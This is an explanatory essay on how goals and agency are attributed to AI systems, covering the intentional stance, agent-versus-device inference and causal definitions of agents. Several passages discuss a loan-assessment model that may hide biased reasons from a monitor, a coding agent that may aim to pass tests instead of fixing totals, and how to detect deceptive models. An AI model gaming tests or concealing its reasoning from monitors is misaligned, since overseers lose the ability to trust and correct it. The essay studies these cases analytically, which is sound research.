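The ratings changed sharply when the AI chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well did not significantly change how far people saw it as the cause. Luck and d'Inverno's distinction between having goals and generating them therefore made little difference to these judgements. However, the first two versions differed in more than autonomy. The user asks for a crime in one and for something innocent in the other, which is reason enough to blame the user less.

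A follow-up study avoids part of this problem by swapping the roles. When an AI told a person to hack the banks, participants rated the person at about 84 as a cause, compared with 62.2 for an AI that a person had told to do the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse than an AI.

The scores also depended on how the story described the AI. In another study, the story divided it into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the means, the tool scored 78.4 as a cause and the model 68.7. The user's score fell to 25.0, from 50.9 in the original version, although the user had done the same thing in both. These are opinions about invented stories, but they suggest that a court or a newspaper could shift responsibility away from a user by describing an agent's components.

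### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which functions to run and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

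Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows as people give up control. Errors accumulate over many steps, and an agent with access to more systems can do more damage. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can run, so they can block dangerous actions in advance. An agent that writes new code may do something dangerous that nobody thought to block. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

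One difficulty is that the shop's coding agent also wrote and ran a program. If that is enough for full autonomy, the proposal rules out ordinary coding agents. If full autonomy also requires escaping limits set in advance, the proposal is far more plausible, but it allows an agent to work unsupervised inside a secure enclosure.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that a fully autonomous general intelligence could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they offer a better objection. They point out that an agent's mistakes in a closed environment can't reach the outside world, and that if the material is too complex for the user to understand, the user's corrections may make the result worse. Anthropic's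 test gives some support to the view that putting a person in the loop does not by itself make an agent safer, since its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human reviewers did.

This objection works only if the environment is closed or another check is reliable enough for the stakes. Anthropic's classifier still let through about one dangerous command in nine, and the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The objection is a good answer to anyone who wants a person to approve every step, but a much weaker defence of agents that nobody can confine or stop, the ones Mitchell and colleagues fear most.

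## Goals and beliefs as descriptions that predict behaviour

Anyone who supervises an agent has to predict what it will do next, and a natural way to do so is to ask what it wants and believes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of describing systems this way, starting with the example of a chess-playing computer.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three strategies that someone playing against a computer could use to predict its next move. He calls these stances.

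In the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing electrical signals through the circuits. This would work in principle, but the calculation is far too long to carry out.

In the design stance, the player ignores the circuits and assumes that every part works as designed. With a copy of the program, the player could follow its instructions by hand and get the same move as the machine, unless the machine breaks down.

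A chess player who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational agent. The player works out the best move given the goal of winning, the rules and what the computer knows about the position, then predicts that the computer will make that move. If the computer would lose a rook later by taking a knight, the player expects it not to take the knight. This prediction fails if the machine breaks down or the program plays badly.

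We can predict a calculator's behaviour from the design stance when it works normally and from the physical stance when it malfunctions. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from either stance, but an opponent could still predict a program's moves by working out which moves would be good for it.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) adds rules for choosing which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. We start with the beliefs it ought to have, which are the truths that matter to its goals and that its experience has made available. Anyone who attributes a false belief has to explain how the system came to hold it. In the discount-code repair, the agent had read the pricing file, so under these rules we would attribute to it the belief that the code rounded each item separately. We would not attribute any belief about the owner's rounding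 policy, because the agent had read nothing about one.

### The argument from prediction

Dennett's case for describing the chess program in this way comes down to three premises:

1. Treating the program as wanting to win and knowing the position predicts its moves reliably, including in positions that nobody has seen before.
2. No cheaper method predicts them as well.
3. If a description predicts reliably and nothing cheaper does as well, people are warranted in using it.

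An opponent is therefore justified in saying that the program wants to win. In 1971 Dennett left open whether the computer really has beliefs, since calling them "belief-analogues" would lead to the same predictions. By 1981 he was arguing that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

Without the second premise, the argument would justify attributing beliefs to almost anything. Dennett applies the intentional stance to thermostats, apple trees and lightning. But "it turns off the boiler at 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behaviour just as well as "it turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough", and is just as short.

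The second premise also depends on who is predicting. Someone who could mentally trace what the machine's circuits do would not need to mention winning. So the argument justifies attributing a goal or belief only relative to a predictor's knowledge and computing power.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two explanations. A "device" follows a rule that maps its inputs to outputs. An "agent" chooses the actions that best serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. The observer first gives each explanation a probability of one half, then works out how probable the recorded behaviour would be under each. Bayes' rule gives the result:

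P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

To calculate P(behaviour | agent), the observer takes a list of possible goals, works out the best actions for each, and counts how often the system took one of them. This probability is an average over all the goals and over different error rates. P(behaviour | device) is a similar average over possible rules.

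We tend to prefer the more compact explanation. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not. But a goal gives the more compact explanation for the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only maps positions to moves, but describing that mapping takes a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

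Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld, a simulated maze of square cells. A triangle moved one cell at a time through a maze with walls and four coloured balloons, each of which was a possible goal. The possible devices chose each move according to the last move and what was in the cell ahead. These inputs give 24 situations, and a rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules.

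| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Almost 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Almost 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 0.999 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | Almost 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned back to another | Agent, if its goal can change | Almost 1 |
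| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 0.92 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon had a probability of about 12 in a million under the agent explanation and 13 in a billion under the device explanation, a ratio of more than 900 to 1, which gives the 0.999. The slow route to the blue balloon was even stronger evidence of a goal, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule was unlikely to lead there.

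"Avoid walls" was not on the list of goals, so the agent explanation could account for the wall-following path only as a poor attempt to reach a balloon. Orseau and colleagues argue that the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" is simple enough that no goal is needed to explain the path, but a longer list of goals would have made the comparison fairer. For the random moves, the device explanation fitted slightly better than the agent explanation, but both fitted badly. The method only compares the two explanations and doesn't test whether either is good.

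*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested only small gridworlds. It would be much harder to list the possible goals of a coding agent, or the rules it might be following.

The method also has a theoretical problem. If the possible devices include every rule a computer could follow, one of them is a program that works out the best actions for a goal. The observer can then describe any agent as a device by adding a fixed amount to the length of the description, however long the agent runs. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising explanations for the computing time they need as well as for their length. This brings the method closer to Dennett's second premise, which is about how much effort prediction takes in practice.

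### Very short records and lucky rocks

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. The first is that it cannot identify goals when behaviour is very simple. A mouse that turns once, left or right, may be after the cheese, but it has only a few possible policies, and each can be stated as briefly as any goal.

Their second objection is that the method relies only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, so the method might wrongly classify it as an agent with that goal.

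The first objection is correct, but an observer can often get around it by watching many trials. The rock is a less convincing example, since "it stays where it is" is a very simple rule and an observer should prefer the device explanation. A harder case is a program that replays a recording of a chess champion's moves. If its opponent happens to make the same replies as in the original game, the program seems to want to win, and no short rule describes its moves. If the opponent changes one reply, the program carries on with moves that no longer make sense. An observer needs to intervene in this way to tell this program from one that plays to win, and Kenton and colleagues base their definition of agents on the same idea, that agents would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

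### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

Even when a system clearly pursues a goal, its behaviour may be consistent with many different goals. This problem is known as underdetermination.

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer from behaviour the utility function it maximises. The key difficulty, according to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), an early paper in the field, is that the same behaviour is optimal for many utility functions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, gives the extreme case of a function that is zero everywhere. If eating and going hungry are both worth 0 to a mouse, then turning left, turning right and falling asleep are all optimal, so this function fits anything the mouse does. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much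 as possible. This excludes the zero function, but it is a rule of thumb and assumes that the system acts optimally.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of optimal behaviour, because people often act against their own interests. An observer then has to infer two things: a utility function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the utility function into behaviour. Any utility function fits any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese. All of these descriptions fit:

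- It wants cheese and plans well.
- It wants nothing, and follows a fixed habit that takes it to the cheese.
- It wants to make exactly the movements that it makes, and always does what it wants most at that moment.
- It wants to avoid cheese, and always chooses the action that serves its goals worst.

Preferring the simplest description does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the utility function. By this measure, describing the mouse as hating cheese and planning perversely is about as simple as describing it as liking cheese and planning well, because reversing both parts takes very little extra code. The descriptions in which the mouse follows a fixed habit or loves particular movements are close to the simplest possible, since an observer can construct them directly from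 the behaviour.

A realistic description of a person must include the strength of each of their biases, so it is probably more complicated than the empty ones. This comparison is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments, for example that people disagree about which choices are rational. Their results also require a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one can make any description short.

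Watching the system for longer wouldn't help, because the proofs hold even if the observer knows exactly what it would do in every state of its environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Dennett openly starts by assuming that a system is rational, and lowers his estimate of its rationality when it makes mistakes, which rules out the perverse mouse. This assumption is sensible for mice, but the observer supplies it rather than inferring it from the mouse's behaviour.

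Requiring a system's supposed beliefs to change sensibly does not help much either. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) considers the requirement that they follow Bayes' rule as new information arrives, and reports that the formal conditions for meeting it are relatively weak. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent, and questions whether algorithms meant to separate agents from non-agents can work even in principle.

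### What behaviour can rule out

Several descriptions can predict the same behaviour, but which one is right matters when circumstances change, because their predictions may then differ. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an agent's behaviour in a new environment can be unpredictable even if the observer knows its goal.

In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works. It then meets patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Only two in five of the earlier patients had good blood pressure. Two different models of what causes recovery fit everything that the AI has seen and done:

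| Patients | Recover with A | Recover with B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, under either model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 | B |
| With the second drug, under the first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 | B |
| With the second drug, under the second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 | A |

An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

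The earlier behaviour does narrow the AI's possible estimates of B's advantage over A among the new patients. The estimate could otherwise be anything from −1 (only A works) to 1 (only B works), but the record limits it to between −0.4 and 0.8. If the whole range were above zero, the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A.

Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in this way. This is easier if the new condition was already common in the old environment, or if the observer has watched the AI in several environments. But if the AI learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice from its past behaviour. They also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have fared equally well if they had belonged to a different group.

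These results assume that the AI is right about its old environment, that it maximises expected utility, and that the observer can see the utility it is maximising. If the AI pursues something that only usually goes along with recorded recovery, the range widens. If the relation between the two is completely unknown, the range is again −1 to 1. A developer who can't tell whether a coding agent is trying to produce correct totals or to pass tests is closer to this last situation than to the medical example.

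### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

One view is that attributing beliefs and desires to language models is warranted because it is useful, and perhaps indispensable. List (2025) argues for this in *Can AI systems have free will?* by comparing AI systems with people, who are made of mindless cells. Economists, historians and lawyers still explain what people do by their beliefs and choices, and would have to abandon most of their explanations if they couldn't. If good explanations are reason enough to treat people as agents, then being made of mindless parts can't by itself disqualify an AI system. In practice, nobody can predict a coding agent's next edit by reading the billions of numbers inside its model, but a reviewer who hears that the agent "thinks the old totals are wrong" knows where to look.

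List concedes that many people will find Dennett's version of this view too dependent on the interpreter. Several attributions can also be equally useful, like the two goals that fit the shop repair. Further tests can often separate two such goals, as defenders of the view can answer, but the results on underdetermination show that the tests do so only when combined with assumptions about the system's rationality.

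On another view, a system has goals and beliefs only if it has internal states that play the right causal role. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. Suppose a man visits an aunt whom he loves and who is about to write her will. Love and the hope of an inheritance both give him a reason to go, but perhaps only one of them caused the visit. Likewise, an AI agent's record may contain a good reason for editing a test, even though that reason played no part in causing the edit.

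*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that some language-model agents have states that play the role of beliefs and desires. Its main example is a group of agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent stores its observations, plans and goals as sentences, and its scaffold passes the relevant ones to the model when the agent plans its day. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. The stored goal combined with information about the world to produce action, much as a person's desire does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that almost all the theories of belief and desire they examine allow such agents to have both. The main exceptions are theories that require conscious experience.

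A goal recorded in a file may not be the one that drives a system's behaviour. For example, a coding agent's notes might list "fix the totals" as its goal while its training pushes it towards passing tests. A language model without a scaffold has no such file, so evidence of its goals or beliefs has to come from inside the model. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed the model's behaviour. This is good evidence of a state that works like a belief about the board, though it doesn't show that the model has goals.

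A more sceptical view is that users project beliefs and desires onto language models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, see no strong evidence that these models have the intentions people attribute to them. Their best argument is that people attribute minds on very little evidence. Viewers of a classic animation of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, conflict and fear. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, credited it with understanding because of superficial cues. Until recently only people could hold a varied conversation, so fluent text strongly suggests a mind to readers. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the way people see faces in clouds. If people would attribute beliefs to a fluent program whether or not it had any, their doing so is not evidence that it has them.

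But explaining why people say something doesn't show that it is false, and Freire and colleagues accept that not every such attribution is mistaken. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever point out that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance may just strengthen the illusion. This worry is reasonable for conversation, but it applies less to an attribution that someone has tested by prediction, because a prediction about which file an agent will edit is right or wrong regardless of how persuasive the agent's summary is.

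The causal view sets the most useful standard of the three, because changing an internal state can distinguish between explanations that fit the same record of behaviour. Without such an experiment, the description "it wants the tests to pass" can still be a good working basis for predicting behaviour on tasks similar to those already observed, but it is a poor basis for confidence about very different tasks.

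### Why animals are easier cases

If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict that it will go towards the cheese. Dennett explains that such predictions rest on an animal's need to survive and on the assumption that natural selection has equipped it to do so. Observers therefore have a good idea of what a mouse wants before they watch it. Language models have no comparable needs, and, as Drexler points out, training a system with reward doesn't mean that it seeks reward.

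It is easier to test what an animal believes than what an AI system believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then goes out and plays. The dog might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, a learned habit is more likely.

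To test a language model, an experimenter has to change the text it receives, and this may change what the model believes. A mouse's beliefs also change with evidence, but an experimenter can't change them by telling it something. Suppose a model tells one user that a bridge is safe, then says in a second conversation that the bridge is unsafe, because the prompt includes an engineer's warning. Anyone comparing the two answers might think the model had lied, but it may have been honest both times. Smith and colleagues found that prompts sometimes appear to alter a model's beliefs in this way.

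Unlike a mouse that sees a cat, the model may also treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. Models usually act as honest assistants, so researchers who need examples of deception often write a fictional scenario that encourages it. If the model then lies, it might be trying to deceive someone, or it might be following what it takes to be an instruction to play a liar. Some researchers think of all a model's dialogue as role-play.

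An advantage of studying language models is that experimenters can run the same scenario repeatedly, changing a single detail each time. Smith and colleagues recommend doing this to find out whether a behaviour is a simple reflex or depends on what the model believes about others. They discuss a model trained to assess loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model began describing applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It might have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think a learned habit is more likely because the training was so narrow. An obvious test would be to tell the model that nobody is checking its summaries any more, though it might not believe this or might take it as part of a story.

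## Agents as systems that would act differently if consequences changed

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay as it is if someone widened the pipe and water could flow past. A program that replays a chess champion's moves is not an agent either, because it would make the same moves if the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game. A small version of this test is to tell a model that nobody checks its summaries any more and see whether it then writes them differently.

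### The slipping mouse

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse can't smell it before moving.

A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square when the cheese is there, or slip to the left when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of eating is therefore:

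0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. An experimenter can now change the consequences of each choice:

| What the experimenter changes | Chance of cheese after choosing right | After choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Mouse ends up where it chose with probability 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
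| Both | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Suppose the mouse has been choosing right, learns that the cheese is now usually on the left, and switches. This choice is a decision because it responds to consequences. A mouse with a fixed habit of turning right would not have switched. Only the location of the cheese has changed, so the mouse is probably after the cheese.

### From experiments to a diagram

Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure that uses two kinds of variables. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion: which way the mouse chose, where it ended up and whether it ate. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how the object-level variable depends on its causes. For the mouse's choice, the mechanism is its decision rule; for its position, the probability of slipping; and for whether it ate, the probability that the cheese is on the right.

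Suppose the mouse runs many times and learns only from earlier runs. If the experimenter moves the cheese for a single run, an object-level change, the mouse finds out too late to respond. If the experimenter changes the probability for every run, a mechanism change, the mouse can learn about it and adapt.

The procedure has three steps:

1. The experimenter holds all the variables fixed except two, changes one of those and checks whether the other responds. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow between them. Doing this for every pair produces a mechanised causal graph. The mouse's graph has arrows from choice to position and from position to meal, and from each mechanism to its own variable. It also has arrows to the decision rule from the slipping probability and the cheese probability.
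2. The experimenter checks which variables the mouse cares about for their own sake. If its position no longer affects its chance of cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so position was only a means to an end. The meal has no further effects in this model, so the mouse's response to the cheese doesn't depend on any. That response should disappear, however, if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up.
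3. An arrow that passes both checks runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. The experimenter marks the meal as the mouse's utility and its choice as its decision, and assigns both to the same agent.

The paper doesn't discuss coding agents, but the check in step 2 could help with the shop repair. An investigator could tell the agent that nobody will run or read the tests again, so passing them would have no further effect. If the agent still adjusted its work to whatever makes the tests pass, that would be evidence that passing was a goal in itself.

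The resulting diagrams can expose mistakes in arguments about safety. An earlier paper proposed a way to stop recommendation systems from pushing people towards more extreme and predictable opinions. Developers would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. The paper's diagram seemed to show that the system would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. By the causal test, the system would therefore be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

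### What the proof assumes

The procedure provably recovers the correct diagram under these assumptions:

- Every agent's decisions can affect its own utility, and separate agents have separate utilities.
- Agents maximise expected utility after every change to a mechanism, which means that they know about the change.
- An agent that is indifferent between several rules always picks the same one.
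- Only decision rules adapt to consequences in this way.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

This test depends heavily on the assumption that the system maximises utility. Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse mouse, which hates cheese and plans badly, would switch sides exactly as a cheese-loving mouse does. Changing the consequences can rule out fixed habits and rocks that succeed by luck, but not perverse planners.

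The assumption that agents have separate utilities fails in some realistic cases. If a person and a robot work towards the same utility, the procedure treats them as a single agent.

### Thermostats and trained policies

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. By the same reasoning, a rock together with the plumber who chose it to fit a pipe is an agent, although the rock alone is not.

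They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Developers usually freeze a policy after training. If someone then swapped the controls of a game, the frozen policy would generally keep pressing the old buttons, while training in the altered game would have produced a different policy. The training process is therefore an agent, but the frozen policy generally is not. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

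Under the causal definition, a frozen policy could play a game brilliantly, or do serious damage, without being an agent. Orseau and colleagues would still call AlphaGo's network an agent. Their definition is more useful for predicting the network's next move under the usual rules, and the causal one for predicting what happens if the rules change.

Unlike a frozen policy, a program that chooses among slot machines and tracks what each one pays out changes its choices as the payouts change. It therefore counts as an agent even if its designers are not considered part of the system.

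### Language models with fixed weights

A language model resembles a frozen policy in that its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while people use it. However, a user can tell it that its actions now have different consequences, and a scaffold can show it the results of what it has done.

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, base their notion of "functional agency" on the causal definition. A system has functional agency if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. They rate a thermostat as having no adaptation. They think a language model adapts through its context (the text it is currently processing) while its weights stay the same. They don't say whether this is the kind of policy change the causal definition requires.

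The following answer extends the definition and is not a published result. If a model's policy is its entire mapping from text to output, the policy never changes, and a message about new consequences is just another input, so the model is not an agent. But the mouse would not be an agent either, because we could describe its brain as a fixed mapping from everything it has experienced to its next turn. Kenton and colleagues avoid this result by letting earlier runs determine the mouse's decision rule for later ones. They also note that it is easy to tell people about new consequences in ordinary language. If we treat a language model in the same way, the text it has already read determines the rule it follows for the rest of the job. The model is then an agent during that job if it changes the rule when the consequences change.

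There is good evidence that behaviour can adapt while weights stay fixed. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that adapting agents through context substantially reduced unfinished attempts on all four of its benchmarks. *Zeva* (2026) describes a robot policy with fixed weights that uses the observed effects of its earlier actions to guide later ones.

It is harder to show that a system has adapted because of the consequences. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions from habits by training an animal or person to earn a reward, making the reward worthless, and checking whether the action stops, as a goal-directed action would, or continues out of habit. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a version of this test for AI agents in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* The experimenter either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase,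 without telling the agent, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The agent then gets no feedback during the test, so it can't learn from it. Schulz and Scheuber warn that behaviour alone still reveals little about the process behind it, because such simple tasks can be solved in many ways.

An agent may not notice a change that nobody announces. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models simulated jobs in fields such as finance and healthcare. For each case, the model chose one of four actions, and a hidden rule determined which was best. Partway through, the rule changed without warning. One factor stopped mattering, another began to matter, and the effect of a third reversed. Among the six models that had been doing better than chance, accuracy immediately fell by an average of 26.9 points. By the end, these models were still 6.9 to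 19.2 points below their earlier level. In 36.3% of the eligible episodes, the model described the rule the same way before and after the change. Such a failure doesn't show that a system is indifferent to consequences, because it may never have learned that they had changed.

Announcing the change in words has its own problems. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted about 94% of further choices. Each model then did writing tasks for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work written for a high-ranked outcome over that for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of comparisons, which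 is no better than chance.

The models could write better, since work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. By the causal test, this is evidence that the outcomes weren't goals that guided how well the models wrote. It is weaker evidence about their goals in general, because the models may not have believed in the sponsor. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no stated cause. Stated consequences can therefore affect what a model does, although this effect might come from training to avoid harmful requests rather than from a goal.

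A more promising approach is to let an agent discover the change through its work. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) starts from a run in which an agent succeeded and identifies a feature of the environment that the agent's strategy relied on. It then changes only that feature, keeping the goal the same and the task solvable. The agent still has to notice the change, but it doesn't have to trust someone else's claim that the change happened.

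### What it takes to adapt well

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it adapts well to a wide enough range of changes. They measure how well it adapts by its regret, the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. An agent with high regret may know very little about its environment.

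An invented example gives the idea of the proof. A man decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. He gains 1 if he takes it on a wet day or leaves it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise, so he should take it whenever rain is more likely than not. At present he always leaves it at home. An experimenter now tells him that a machine will force rain on a certain share of days, chosen at random, and gradually raises that share. The man starts taking his umbrella when it passes one day in three. At that point he must think that the total chance of rain is one half, so he must put the natural chance at one in four:

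1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

Changing other variables would reveal what the man knows about causes. If he understood the weather, he would ignore a low reading once the experimenter told him that someone had pushed down the barometer's needle. A real fall in air pressure could change his decision.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent always chooses the best policy, such switching points reveal the causal relations among all the variables that affect its utility. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the recovered model may miss weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies after such changes.

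The result complements the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, in which an AI's record with its earlier patients fitted two models of what causes recovery. Those models could be distinguished if the AI made good decisions across every relevant change to the environment, not just in one environment.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent copes with a very large set of changes, which includes interventions on every variable in its environment and random mixtures of them.
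- It knows what has changed, but has no opportunity to retrain. This is easier than having to detect the change, so any knowledge that the agent needs here it also needs in the harder case.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the utility, just as taking an umbrella does not affect the rain.
- The numbers describing the environment don't happen to cancel out exactly. The theorem holds for "almost all" decision problems, and the exceptions require such coincidences.

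The slipping mouse violates the fourth assumption because its choice affects its position. Almost everything a coding agent does violates it too, since its actions change its environment. Richens and Everitt expected that later work could remove this restriction. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the theorem to some sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result, except that an agent that cares only about immediate outcomes can act optimally without learning how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although random behaviour yields a less accurate model.

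In the theorem, saying that an agent has "learned" a causal model means that somebody who knew its policy under every change could reconstruct the model from that policy. The agent need not store the model separately or consciously reason with it. The range of changes is also far wider than any ordinary test covers. Richens and Everitt expect that an observer could recover some causal knowledge, but not a complete model, from agents that cope with fewer changes. This is probably the more realistic expectation for current AI systems.

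### Where the causal test is hard to apply

To run the causal test, an experimenter must be able to change the consequences of a system's actions and let the system learn of the change. An experimenter can do this with a coding agent by copying its files, altering what a command does and running the same job again. Experimenters can rarely do this with a government, or with an AI system already in use in a hospital.

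The full procedure also takes a lot of computation. For each pair of variables, it may have to try every combination of values for all the others. With only 20 yes-or-no variables, that is up to 2^18, or about 262,000, combinations for a single pair. Faster methods exist, but they need further assumptions.

The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer gives correct readings. If the model contains all three, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer as a decision. If it includes the blueprint but leaves out the readings, the procedure labels the thermometer as the goal. All three descriptions are reasonable, but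 the second does not show that a thermometer makes decisions.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a more basic objection, that the definition never specifies what makes a variable a mechanism. We can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. This gap in the formal definition matters less in a laboratory, because the experimenter can treat something as a mechanism if it stays the same over many runs or if they can announce it to the system beforehand.

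The number of agents in a model can depend on how detailed the model is. In a common reinforcement-learning design, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses actions using those predictions. A detailed model contains two agents, since the critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor aims for a high score from the critic. A model with fewer variables contains a single agent that aims for reward. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) works out mathematically how the two descriptions fit together. Kenton wrote in an online comment that he expects some agency to remain when a model is redrawn with coarser variables, although he had no proof. He does not expect the number of agents, or which variables count as decisions and goals, to stay the same.

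## Where the agent's boundary lies and whether agency depends on the observer

The causal test can find one agent or two in the same system, depending on which variables the experimenter includes. Other accounts of agency face a similar difficulty, because researchers have to decide where a system ends and its environment begins before asking what the system does. The boundary is easy to draw for a mouse, which has skin, but harder for a coding agent, which has no physical surface and may run one conversation on many computers.

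### Conditions for agency

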